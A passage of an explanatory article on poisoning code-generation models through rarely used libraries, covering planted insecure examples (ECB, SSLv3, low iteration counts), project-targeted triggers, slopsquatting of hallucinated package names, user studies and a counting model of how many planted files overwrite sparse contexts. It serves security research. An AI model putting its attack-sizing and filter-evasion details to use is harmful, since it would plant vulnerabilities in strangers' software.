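# Poisoning code models through rarely used libraries and API patterns

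## Code models, their training data and rarely used libraries

A code model is a language model that completes or writes program code, either alone or inside a coding assistant. Developers train these models on published code, much of it from GitHub, where anyone can share a project. An attacker can publish files there too, and a model trained on them may suggest insecure code to people who have never seen those files. Even without planted files, code models sometimes refer to software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can then create a package under the invented name.

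Both problems are plausibly worse for libraries that few programmers use, because the training data contains little legitimate code that uses them. Experiments support part of this, and the rest is inference. Separating the two requires some background on how the models learn and what data they learn from.

### How a code model learns

Training software first cuts each file into tokens, short strings of characters such as a word, a piece of a name or a bracket. Given the tokens up to some point in the file, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software compares this prediction with the token that really stands there and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right token becomes a little more probable. For a file with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training tries to make this sum small:

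L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

To produce a suggestion, the assistant picks a probable next token, appends it to the code and repeats the step.

The sum doesn't measure whether the code works or is safe. Suppose a hundred training files contain the same few lines, after which ninety continue with option A and ten with option B. The sum is smallest when the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, even if B is the better choice. In practice, hardly any two files contain exactly the same preceding lines, and a model also applies patterns from code that only looks similar. This lets it complete a call to a library that barely appears in its training data, but it also means the guess may follow the conventions of other libraries.

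*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Python's module for encrypted connections, where the programmer has to name a protocol version. The most common choice in GitHub repositories was PROTOCOL_SSLv23, which happened to be safe because, despite its name, it excludes the broken versions 2 and 3 of SSL. Deep TabNine, a code completion tool of the time, usually suggested it too. The insecure PROTOCOL_SSLv3 has an almost identical name and was still common in older code.

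Models are usually trained in two stages. Pre-training, the longer stage, uses as broad a collection of data as the developers can assemble. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set chosen for a purpose. GPT-2, one of the models behind the completion tools of 2020, was typically pre-trained on web text and then fine-tuned for a task such as code completion. Newer models train on code from the start. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a pre-training corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that mixes web text and mathematics with source code, some from public repositories and some synthetic. A model can also train on the same file more than once. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports training runs of 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, while the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) puts The Stack v2, the corpus used in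 those runs, at about 900 billion, which implies several passes over the same material.

Most developers of code models do not release their training data, so open corpora give the best view of it. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, holds more than 110 terabytes of source code from 224 million GitHub repositories. The version meant for training holds 15.9 terabytes from 173 million repositories, or roughly 4.9 trillion tokens, about nine times the training set of the previous edition. The article *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that the crawl, which ended in August 2025, includes a good deal of code that AI models wrote or helped to write.

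Crawled code goes through several filters before it is used for training. Hugging Face excludes files whose licences restrict reuse, replaces personal data such as email addresses and passwords with placeholders, and drops files that look machine-generated, such as those with extremely long lines. It also groups files that overlap by about 70 percent or more and keeps only the one from the repository with the most stars (GitHub users star repositories they approve of). *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes much the same steps as common practice. None of these steps tests whether the code is secure, and Hugging Face warns that the corpus may contain malicious code.

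Stars are weak evidence that code is trustworthy. Schuster and colleagues noted that 600 stars were enough to rank a repository among the top 5,000 for Python, and that online services sold stars. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) still drew one of its two training sets from the 10,000 most-starred repositories, although its Python set came from about 740,000 repositories.

### Libraries, packages and registries

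Programmers rarely write everything themselves. A library is a body of ready-made code that other programs can use, and its API (application programming interface) is the set of functions and options through which they use it. The following program relies on Beautiful Soup, a Python library for reading web pages:

```python
# Installed beforehand with: pip install beautifulsoup4
from bs4 import BeautifulSoup

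page = BeautifulSoup("<p>Good morning</p>", "html.parser")
print(page.p.text)   # prints: Good morning
```

The `import` line makes the library available to the program. The next line uses the API by passing `BeautifulSoup` a piece of a web page and an option, `"html.parser"`, that sets how to read it. Many security mistakes involve options like this, where one word determines how a library encrypts a file or checks a certificate.

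Developers distribute a library as a package, under a name that an installation tool can look up. The command in the comment installs the package named `beautifulsoup4`, while the program imports a module named `bs4`. Python does not require the two names to match, so someone who sees only the program cannot be sure what to install. The obvious guess is that the names are the same, which is often but not always true.

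The installation tool fetches libraries by name from a public store called a package registry. Python's main registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. Li, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual*, collected 3,749,794 package entries from npm and 725,184 from PyPI in January 2026. Two months later, piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) found 736,344 PyPI packages with at least one released version, 29.3 percent of which had only ever had one. PyPI's front page showed 928,990 projects in October 2026. The three PyPI figures may not count exactly the same thing, so the differences between them are a poor measure of growth.

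Neither registry reviews packages before publishing them. According to *categorizing package registries* (2025), a person opens an account and runs a publishing command, and the package is available within seconds. PyPI treats some spellings as the same name by converting underscores and dots to hyphens. Apart from such rules, anyone can generally register an unclaimed name.

### How unevenly programmers use libraries

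Having a place in a registry does not mean having users. *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) extracted the packages that 798,669 Python scripts from 16,887 GitHub repositories used. Of the 39,841 distinct names, 18,466 existed on PyPI, and most of those hardly ever occurred:

| Scripts that use the package | Packages on PyPI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,303 | 28.7% |
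| 2 to 10 | 7,014 | 38.0% |
| 11 to 100 | 4,662 | 25.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1,326 | 7.2% |
| more than 1,000 | 161 | 0.9% |

Two-thirds of the packages appeared in ten scripts or fewer. The numerical library numpy appeared in 22.5 percent of all scripts, and the machine learning library torch in 16.5 percent.

The count is slightly imprecise because it matches libraries by name. Several of the most frequent names, including `typing`, `logging` and `argparse`, belong to modules that come with Python. The study apparently counted them as PyPI packages because PyPI lists packages under the same names. It attributes most of the names missing from PyPI to in-house code, system modules and old versions, though some could be missing because a package's import name differs from its PyPI name.

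Other data show the same imbalance. *So Much in So Little* (2022) examined 7,132 Python projects from 2020 and found that 54.6 percent of libraries appeared in a single project and 89.3 percent in ten or fewer. Library use roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most popular item is used about a tenth as often as the most popular one. *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) counted nearly 2.5 million imports of 4,366 libraries in Python posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The top 0.4 percent of libraries, or about 17, accounted for half of the imports, and the top 7 percent accounted for 90 percent.

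These samples show the shape of the distribution more reliably than the number of files a given library has in a real training set. The Stack v3 covers around ten thousand times as many repositories as the 2025 study, across all languages, so a library that occurs once in the sample may well have hundreds of files in the corpus, though it would still be rare compared with numpy. Import counts cannot show whether an attacker benefits from a low absolute number of files or from a low share.

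The counts also show only how often each library is imported, so they don't reveal rare API patterns within popular libraries. A very popular library can have functions that almost nobody calls, and a program can combine common functions in an uncommon way.

### Planted examples and invented names

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure. The difference affects how realistic an attack is, because model poisoning requires access to some part of the chain that produces or delivers the model, while owning a public repository that ends up in the corpus can be enough for data poisoning.

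An encryption setting serves to introduce the remaining terms. A program that encrypts data with AES, a standard cipher, usually has to choose a mode of operation. The mode known as ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so that identical blocks come out identical and patterns in the original stay visible. Suppose an attacker wants a code model to suggest ECB:

- The trigger context is the surrounding code in which the attacker wants the suggestion to change, here the lines that lead up to the choice of mode.
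- The target completion is the insecure code that the attacker wants suggested there, here ECB. Many papers use the word "bait" or "payload".
- A clean example is an honest training file that contains the trigger context. Its author may have chosen a good mode or a bad one, since programmers do still use ECB by mistake.
- A planted example is a training file, added by the attacker, that pairs the trigger context with the target completion.

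In much of the wider literature on poisoning, the trigger is an odd string such as "cf" that the attacker later inserts into the model's input. An attacker who wants to influence strangers' code cannot control what they type. The trigger must therefore be something that programmers write of their own accord, as Schuster and colleagues observed when they carried out the first poisoning attack on code completion. A call to a particular library fits that requirement well. If the library is obscure, the training data will also contain few clean examples of the call, but the attack will reach fewer programmers because few will ever type it.

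In poisoning, one of two routes to harm, the attacker publishes planted examples of insecure library use. A model developer collects them along with millions of legitimate files, and the trained model suggests the insecure use to a programmer, who may accept it. The library is usually genuine and harmless, and the damage comes from how the new program uses it. The attacker does all the work before training, with no guarantee that the planted files will pass the filters.

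The other route starts from a package hallucination, a model's reference to a package that does not exist in the registry. This happens without any tampering with the training data, and often enough that researchers have measured how frequently models repeat the same invented names. An attacker who learns of such a name can register it and upload malicious code, a practice known as slopsquatting. Anyone who later follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's package. The attacker acts after training and succeeds only if the model repeats the name. Rarity could also play a part here, since a model has little information about obscure packages, but this mechanism differs from overwriting a few clean examples and needs its own evidence.

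The damage a bad suggestion can do depends on the tool around the model. An editor that completes a line only inserts text, and the programmer decides what to do with it. If the text imports a package that is missing from the machine, the program stops with an error, and a person decides what to install. A coding agent is a code model that can run commands. It may search the documentation, edit several files, install whatever the code appears to need and run the result, in some configurations without asking anyone. If the model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the installation fails, and the agent can notice and correct the mistake. Once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, and the attacker's code may run on the machine before a person has read any of the program. An attacker can also influence an agent without poisoning its training data, by planting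 an instruction on a documentation page that the agent reads while it works.

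## How planted code changes what a model suggests

Schuster and colleagues presented their attack on code completion at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. They tested it on two models that are now outdated: GPT-2, with a little over 100 million parameters, and Pythia, an older type of network that Microsoft had used in a code completion extension. Because the models were small, each took only 12 to 15 hours to train on a single graphics card, so the team could train new ones with planted files in the data and compare them with clean ones. The experiment shows the mechanism clearly, but it is a poor guide to how many files an attacker would need against a current model.

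### What the attacker controls

In the data-poisoning version of the attack, the attacker can only publish files and does not need to know the exact model. It helps to know a few basic facts about the tool, such as whether it takes comments into account, but anyone can learn these by trying it.

An attacker still has to get the planted files into the training corpus. In 2020 developers typically picked repositories by star count. Schuster and colleagues did the same, taking the 3,400 top-starred Python repositories with usable files, training on 2,800 of them and keeping the rest for validation and testing. Stars were still used in later work. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) describes a corpus of repositories with at least 50 stars each, capped at about 25,000 repositories per language. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues,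 2024) reports that dealers usually sell stars in batches of 50 or 100. A single purchase could therefore have met the 50-star minimum.

He and colleagues searched GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 and identified about six million suspected fake stars. In July 2024, the peak month, 16.66 percent of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars had apparently run a fake star campaign. Most of these campaigns seem to have promoted phishing and malware rather than tried to poison training data. About 90 percent of the repositories involved had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, whereas an attacker who buys stars to get a repository into a training corpus needs it to stay online until the next crawl.

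Planted code may not need stars to get into training data. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model trained only on files from repositories with at least five stars did significantly worse on programming tests than a model trained without that filter. *Dolma* (2024) still describes dropping repositories with few or no stars, but the pipeline in *Seed-Coder* (2025) relies on language models to rate the quality of code from GitHub. Buying stars would do little to get planted files past that kind of filter, because the files would have to look like good code.

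### Three insecure choices

The attack needs a place in a program where the programmer has to pick an option and where a dangerous option looks ordinary. Schuster and colleagues chose three such places. In Python they look roughly like this, here with an acceptable option filled in:

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)           # encryption mode
context = ssl.SSLContext(ssl.PROTOCOL_SSLv23)     # protocol version
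kdf = PBKDF2HMAC(algorithm=hashes.SHA256(), length=32,
                 salt=salt, iterations=100000)    # number of iterations
```

The first target completion was ECB mode, which leaves repetition in the data visible. If a clinic encrypts each patient's diagnosis separately in this mode with the same key, a thief who copies the database can see, without breaking the cipher, which patients share a diagnosis.

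The second was SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections. An attacker positioned between two connected computers can exploit its flaws to steal login credentials or other secrets. Many networking libraries still supported SSLv3 when Schuster and colleagues wrote, so a program set to use it would often run normally.

The third was a low iteration count in password-based encryption, where a program turns a password into an encryption key by applying a hash function many times. The repetition slows down anyone trying to guess the password, because they must repeat the hashing for every guess. Guidance from 2010, which Schuster and colleagues cite, recommended at least 1,000 iterations. If a programmer uses 10 instead, the same computer can test about a hundred times as many passwords in an hour.

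Programmers already make all three mistakes on their own. This helps the attacker, because a suggestion to use ECB looks like something a competent colleague might have written.

To make the planted examples, the team searched popular repositories for lines where programmers make one of these choices. They copied ordinary files, inserted such a line into each copy and changed the option to the insecure one. The files had to be valid Python but did not have to work, because nobody runs training files. Most attacks used 800 insecure files. For ECB and SSLv3, the team added 800 more files that used other parts of the same library, so that the model would not suggest the insecure option every time the library appeared.

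The files containing the inserted lines differ, but the call to the library stays much the same. Ordinary training is therefore likely to make the model associate the insecure option with the call itself, and the effect carries over to programs that the attacker has never seen.

### What happened to the suggestions

Schuster and colleagues put the planted files for all the attacks into one training set and trained each type of model on it. To test the models, they sampled 1,500 files from repositories outside the training set, inserted lines that call for an encryption mode, a protocol version or an iteration count, and recorded what the model suggested. They imitated a real completion tool, which combines a model with a program that works out the valid options. For the encryption mode and the protocol version, the model ranked only the options that the library offers. For the iteration count,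 it ranked every number in its vocabulary.

Each cell in the following table shows the clean model's value, then the poisoned model's. The last column is the average probability that the model gave to the insecure option.

| Model | Insecure option | Top suggestion | Among the top five | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 0.0% → 100.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 7.8% → 88.2% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% | 91.2% → 100.0% | 21.4% → 60.9% |
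| GPT-2 | Few iterations | 0.6% → 77.4% | 96.6% → 99.9% | 8.0% → 24.5% |
| Pythia | ECB | 0.0% → 0.0% | 72.8% → 91.8% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0.0% → 39.5% | 4.2% → 93.4% | 0.0% → 36.9% |

All three attacks worked on GPT-2 by moving the insecure option to the top of the model's suggestions. The clean model already had that option among its first five suggestions in more than 90 percent of the files. For the iteration count, an average probability of 24.5 percent was enough to make the insecure value the top suggestion in most files, because the remaining probability was spread across many other numbers.

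The attack on Pythia's choice of encryption mode failed completely by the measure that matters most. ECB appeared more often among the first five suggestions, but it never came first. Schuster and colleagues note that Pythia is less susceptible to this attack without explaining why. Unfamiliarity with ECB is not an obvious explanation, since the clean Pythia model listed ECB among its top five far more often than SSLv3, and yet the attack succeeded with SSLv3. The two libraries offer different sets of options, so the comparison is rough. It is still a warning against reading the GPT-2 figures as what 800 files do to code models in general. (Pythia could not take part in the third attack because it only predicted attributes of objects and modules, never plain numbers.)

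Testing only the general quality of these models would not have revealed the poisoning. The clean GPT-2 model had the right completion among its first five suggestions 92.7 percent of the time, and the data-poisoned versions scored between 92.6 and 92.9 percent. But accuracy fell in code close to the trigger context. When a program used other parts of the SSL module, the share of correct first suggestions fell from 41 to 29 percent on average across the poisoned models, and for the AES module it fell from 60 to 50 percent. A general benchmark contains too few such lines for these drops to affect the score.

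It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a real corpus, because the team added the planted files directly to the training set rather than relying on a crawl to collect them. The files were also lightly edited copies of others in the same corpus, so a near-duplicate filter like Hugging Face's would probably have removed many of them.

The other uncertainty is scale. The test repositories with more than ten files had 94 files on average. If that roughly holds for the 2,800 training repositories, the 800 planted files made up about 0.3 percent of the corpus, a share no attacker could realistically reach in a corpus of 173 million repositories. The share was much higher within the trigger context, which is code that selects an AES mode. Only 2 percent of the training repositories, or about 56, contained such code, so the planted examples may well have outnumbered the clean ones. Later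 experiments, covered in a following section, give more direct evidence on whether this is why the attack succeeded.

### Aiming at a single project

If an attack changes the suggestion for everyone who writes encryption code, many people could notice it. An attacker may also want to target only one company or program. Schuster and colleagues therefore designed a targeted variant meant to produce the insecure suggestion only in files from a chosen project.

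The model has no information about who is using it, but it receives the code above the cursor, which often identifies the project. Nearly every file in a project may import one of the project's own modules or begin with the same copyright notice. In Sugar Tensor, an add-on for the TensorFlow library, a line with the author's email address identified 92 percent of the files. Two module names identified 77 percent of the files in vj4, a platform for programming competitions. Neither project's features appeared in any of 1,000 files sampled from other repositories. Some projects are harder to recognise. Up to three features, none of them based on comments, were enough to cover more than half of the files in about 50 percent of the repositories examined.

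The attacker then has to plant both insecure examples that contain the project's feature and secure examples that lack it. A model that fits both groups has to use the feature to tell them apart. The trigger context becomes the library call combined with the feature, and hardly any unpoisoned file outside the project contains both.

One of the targets was basicRAT, a small program for controlling a computer remotely, written for research. Its files open with a common line that declares the text encoding, followed by two line breaks and an empty comment line. About 10 percent of the training files contained the encoding line, but only 0.1 percent of a random sample had the whole pattern. Because 2 percent of repositories contain code that selects an AES mode, the expected overlap is:

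0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002

That is about two files in every 100,000 repositories outside basicRAT. The calculation assumes that the opening lines are unrelated to whether a project uses AES, and its 2 percent figure comes from a corpus of popular Python projects. Even at that rate, a million similar repositories would contain about 20 files that trigger the attack by accident.

Before the attack, GPT-2 assigned a probability of 91.7 percent to CBC mode and 3.8 percent to ECB at the relevant line in basicRAT. After the attack, it assigned ECB 100 percent, after rounding. In four files from other projects, the average probability of ECB fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent, so the poisoned model's suggestions there were slightly safer than the clean model's. However, this result came from model poisoning, which here meant fine-tuning an already trained model on the planted files.

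Data poisoning was much less precise. The next table shows how often the insecure option became GPT-2's top suggestion in targeted files and in other files. Before the attacks, all these figures were below 4 percent.

| Method | Insecure option | Targeted files | Other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | ECB | 73.6% | 0.3% |
| Model poisoning | SSLv3 | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| Model poisoning | Few iterations | 71.5% | 0.1% |
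| Data poisoning | ECB | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| Data poisoning | SSLv3 | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Data poisoning | Few iterations | 37.7% | 25.4% |

With data poisoning, ECB came first in about half of the targeted files and in more than a fifth of the files that the attack was supposed to leave alone. The attack also needed many files, 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure for each target. Pythia's results again differed, as SSLv3 became its top suggestion in 96.7 percent of targeted files and 11.7 percent of others, but ECB never came first in either group.

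The two methods probably produce different results because their training rewards different things. In model poisoning, the final round of training uses only the planted files and scores only the choice the attacker cares about. In data poisoning, the same lines are mixed with everything else in the corpus, so the model may learn that ECB often follows the call without fully learning the condition attached to it. This explanation is an inference that the team did not test. The data-poisoning results are also based on only three repositories for each insecure option.

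More recent work on narrow triggers still uses the stronger method. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used a programmer's formatting style as the trigger on much larger models and reached success rates of up to 95 percent, but its attacker fine-tunes a model and then persuades people to download it. If an attacker can only plant files, the early experiment gives little reason to expect the effect to stay within one project.

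### Whether developers accept the suggestions

An insecure suggestion does no harm until someone uses it. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee et al., 2023) tested this last step with 30 professional developers from three companies, who had an average of ten years of programming experience. Twelve of them worked mainly in cybersecurity.

The researchers divided the developers into three groups of ten, with four security specialists in each. One group had a completion tool, which proposes the next piece of code while the programmer types. Another had a generation tool, which writes a whole block of code from a description in English. Both tools ran on CodeGen, an open 6.1-billion-parameter model that the researchers had poisoned. The third group had no AI tool, and all of them could search the web. None of the developers knew that the tools were poisoned or what the researchers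 were looking for.

Each developer had three tasks. The first was to encrypt social security numbers with AES, for which the poisoned model suggested ECB mode and a key written into the program. The second was to query a database, for which the model suggested putting the user's input directly into the query, which allows an attacker to insert database commands (SQL injection). The third was to look up a domain's IP address by running a system command, for which the model suggested an option that can let an attacker run other commands on the machine.

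The table counts the developers whose finished code had each flaw. Brackets show how many of them took the flaw from the tool's suggestion.

| Flaw | No AI tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| ECB mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
| System command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

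(One developer without a tool failed to finish the encryption task.)

Developers with the generation tool adopted the planted flaw in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for the completion tool. The ECB row is the easiest to interpret, because hardly anyone chose that mode without a tool. In the database row, by contrast, nine out of ten developers wrote a vulnerable query without a tool, so poisoning changed where the mistake came from but left its frequency about the same.

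Oh and colleagues report statistically significant differences between the groups, with a chi-squared value of 15.5 for vulnerable code. That value comes from treating all 118 outcomes in the table as independent, but almost every developer contributed four of them, and someone who accepts one suggestion uncritically will probably accept the next. The evidence is therefore weaker than it would be if the outcomes were independent. For ECB and the generation tool, the gap between one in nine and eight in ten is still hard to attribute to chance.

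The completion tool did less damage mainly because most developers using it first looked for an example on the web. Some pasted in the whole example, so the tool had no chance to suggest anything. Others typed it out and ignored the suggestions because they already knew what they were going to write. One developer had chosen the secure CBC mode but accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB while trying to fix an unrelated error. He later accepted the fixed key as well because he did not want to work out the right key length.

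The developers with the generation tool mostly started by using it. They typed a short request, skimmed the result and checked that it ran, which insecure code usually does. Only three of the ten rejected or repaired any of the planted flaws. One of them replaced ECB with a secure mode but kept the fixed key. Another, without thinking about security, avoided two of the insecure suggestions because he was unsure whether the tool's code would work.

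Expertise did not clearly protect participants. All six non-specialists with the completion tool ended up with a secure encryption mode, while three of the four specialists ended up with ECB, which is insecure. The groups are far too small to conclude that specialists do worse, and some of the specialists did not know much about cryptography. They also said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available.

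Trust in the tools did not match the actual risk. In a separate survey of 238 people, most of them students, Oh and colleagues found that 50.8 percent often or always trusted code from completion tools, but only 12.2 percent said this of generation tools. Yet developers followed bad suggestions more often when they used the generation tool.

Oh and colleagues did not include a group with an unpoisoned assistant, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the effect came from poisoning and how much from relying on an AI tool. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied an ordinary assistant. They gave 44 professional developers two security tasks in Java, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. Copilot helped them write working code but did not significantly improve its security. The developers knew the researchers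 would assess security, yet only two mentioned it in their requests to Copilot, and many did not realise their finished code was insecure. The two studies' tasks differ too much for us to isolate the effect of poisoning by comparing their figures, but developers who overlook a model's ordinary mistakes are unlikely to catch mistakes an attacker has planted.

These results mean that, for the completion attack Schuster and colleagues demonstrated, the share of insecure suggestions is a poor estimate of the share of insecure programs. In the user study, only three of ten developers with a completion tool ended up with ECB. The gap between the two shares has probably narrowed since, because programmers now let the model write much more of their code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, reports that they had begun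 to think about security when reviewing code instead of while writing it. The developers with the generation tool in the earlier study worked in a similar order, and their reviews missed most of the flaws.

All the tasks in the user study involved widely used tools, which may have protected some participants. Four developers without an AI tool found the same web page, whose example used a secure encryption mode. Others followed the official documentation, which recommended one. A programmer working with an obscure library may find no such example and so have less to compare the model's suggestion with. Neither user study tested this, but it is a reason to suspect that rarity helps an attacker after training as well as during it.

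## Why a context with few clean examples should be easier to overwrite

In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, the planted files were a small part of the corpus but may well have supplied most of the examples of the trigger context. If only the trigger context matters, the planted examples have to outweigh just the clean examples of that context, not the whole corpus. A rarely used library may have only a few dozen clean examples.

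This is plausible because a file that never calls the library gives the model little information about what should follow the call. Millions of such files should therefore do little to correct poisoned behavior there. The best-known version of this argument concerns image-generation models.

### Concept sparsity in image models

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) attacked text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures to draw what a user describes. Their attacker publishes misleading pictures so that a model trained on them draws, say, a cat whenever someone asks for a dog. (They proposed this as a way for artists to deter companies from training on their work without permission.) Earlier attacks on image classifiers had to poison at least 5 percent of the training data, and for some goals 20 percent. For a model that learns from 600 million pictures, 5 percent would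 be 30 million.

Shan and colleagues argued that only a small part of the data concerns any one subject, so its total size is the wrong figure to look at. They examined LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures, and treated every noun in the captions as a concept. More than 92 percent of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04 percent of the captions, which they called concept sparsity.

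Even 0.04 percent of the collection is 240,000 pictures. "Alien", the rarest of ten popular examples in the paper, had about 52,000. The paper's abstract puts the usual number per concept in the thousands, which may be true of obscure nouns. Counting a single word also misses pictures of closely related things. "Sculpture" and "anime" are about equally rare as words, at 0.032 and 0.027 percent of the collection, but with related concepts included, their shares rise to 0.98 and 0.036 percent, about a 27-fold difference.

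The team first tried a simple attack, pairing captions that mention one concept with pictures of another. They trained a model from scratch on a million captioned pictures and attacked 121 concepts, which had an average of 2,260 related clean pictures each. With 500 poisoned pictures, an automatic classifier judged the attack successful in 77 percent of the generated images, and with 1,000 in 92 percent. The poisoned pictures were still a minority of those related to the concept, at about 18 and 31 percent respectively.

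These rates are optimistic for an attacker targeting code, because an image attack counted as successful if the picture no longer showed the requested concept, whatever it showed instead. An attacker who wants insecure code needs the model to produce one particular completion, which is harder than preventing the correct one.

Two other tests address sparsity. In the first, which covered 15 concepts, the attack worked better on the rarer ones, and frequency predicted success better when the count included related concepts. Concepts differ in other ways too, so something other than frequency could explain this result. In the second test, the team added clean pictures related to a concept and measured how many poisoned ones they needed for a success rate of 90 percent. The number rose linearly with the amount of clean data and averaged 2 percent of it. This is better evidence that clean examples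 protect a concept, because the researchers varied the clean data themselves.

The 2 percent figure comes from a refined attack that alters pictures imperceptibly, so that the model processes a picture of a dog much as it would one of a cat. About 100 such pictures were often enough for the attack to work. Code has no exact equivalent of an invisible pixel change, so neither number applies to it.

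One result is harder to reconcile with the argument. Shan and colleagues also continued training three finished models, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 new pictures plus the poisoned ones. These models had already learned each concept from about 986,000 clean pictures on average, yet attacks with 750 poisoned pictures of the simple kind succeeded 85 percent of the time. Timing may partly explain this. If the new pictures had the same mix of subjects as the old ones, only about 160 of them would have shown the concept, so the poisoned pictures would have outnumbered the clean ones in the latest round of training. The clean examples from the earlier round evidently gave much less protection than one would expect from their number.

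### A counting model for code

In code, a trigger context is the counterpart of a concept, and it is sparse when the training data contains few clean examples of it. The number of examples may matter for language models as well as image models. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that a model's accuracy on a fact correlates with how often the fact occurs in its pre-training data.

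A simple formula shows what the argument would imply for code. It is an illustration and not a law of neural networks:

P(target) = (c + a·q) / (n + c + a)

P(target) is the probability that the model gives to the target completion in the trigger context. The other letters have these meanings:

- n is the number of clean examples. For simplicity, none of them contains the target completion.
- c is the number of planted examples, all of which contain it.
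- q is the prior of the completion, or how likely the model would be to give it without any poisoning.
- a is the weight of what the model infers from similar code, expressed as a number of examples.

The formula divides the number of examples that favour the target by the total number of examples. The terms with *a* make the model behave as if it had been trained on a few more examples of the context, of which a share *q* contained the target. With no clean or planted examples, the probability of the target is *q*.

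Suppose that a is 20 and q is 0.05, so that a·q is 1. To find how many planted examples bring the probability to 50 percent, set the fraction equal to one half and solve for c:

c = n + a·(1 − 2q) = n + 18

A context with 20 clean examples then takes 38 planted files, and one with 2,000 takes 2,018. With only 50 files, the attacker reaches 51/90, or about 57 percent, in the sparse context and 51/2,070, or about 2.5 percent, in the common one.

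A probability of 50 percent is enough to make the target the top suggestion, but a lower one can be enough if the clean examples are split among several options. If 2,000 clean examples divide evenly among four acceptable options, each option has only 500, and the attacker needs roughly 500 planted files to overtake each of them.

The formula does not include the total size of the corpus, so 50 planted files against 20 clean ones give 57 percent whether the corpus holds a million files or a hundred million. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found a similar independence from corpus size, though with an artificial trigger phrase. A larger crawl can still help the defender by bringing in more clean examples. If it raises the number of clean files from 20 to 200, the same 50 planted files reach only 19 percent.

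The training loss gives another reason to expect that a context with few clean examples is easier to overwrite. If a model gives the insecure option a probability of one half, it has at most one half left for whatever a clean example contains. Each clean example then adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss compared with a perfect prediction. The total is at least about 14 for 20 clean examples and about 1,386 for 2,000. The planted examples have to reduce the loss enough to offset this added loss before training favours the insecure option.

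Research on classifiers found a similar relation. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks that make a classifier fail on one subgroup of a large, varied dataset. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) measured how much poison it took to make simple linear classifiers misclassify at least half of a chosen subgroup. The attack was much easier when the attacker's target classifier had almost the same loss on clean data as the original. But in datasets whose classes overlapped heavily, nearly all subgroups were vulnerable, and to a similar degree. These classifiers were far simpler than a code model, so the results support the reasoning but don't show how much poison a code model would take.

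### Three meanings of rarity

"Rare" can describe the clean examples, the target completion or a share of the whole corpus, and each kind of rarity affects an attack differently.

A trigger context with few clean examples has a small n. This is the kind of rarity that should help an attacker.

A target completion that is rare everywhere has a low prior q, which works against the attacker because the planted examples have to teach the model something it would hardly ever write. With a at 20 the effect is small. If the model relies more on similar code and a is 200, a context with 20 clean examples takes 200 planted files at a prior of 0.05 but only 60 at a prior of 0.4. With 2,000 clean examples, the two priors require nearly the same number of files, 2,180 and 2,040. The prior therefore matters most in contexts with few clean examples. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023)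 gives this kind of rarity as the reason its attacks struggled most in one trial, where the target completion occurred only seven times in 18,310 repositories.

An obscure library can be rare in both of these ways. Few files call it, and its insecure option may have a name that appears nowhere else. The small number of clean examples helps the attacker, but the unfamiliar completion makes the attack harder. This difficulty is smaller if the option resembles one that programmers often use elsewhere. For example, the popular Python library requests has a setting, `verify=False`, that turns off the check of a website's certificate. A model that has seen this setting often may readily write it for another library too.

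A context is not easier to overwrite just because its clean examples are a small share of the whole corpus. Twenty clean examples in a corpus of a million files and 2,000 in a corpus of a hundred million are both 0.002 percent, but in the worked example, overwriting the first context takes 38 planted files and overwriting the second takes 2,018. The 0.04 percent threshold in the Nightshade study is also a share, and one can tell little about difficulty from it without knowing that the collection holds 600 million pictures.

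### Ease against reach

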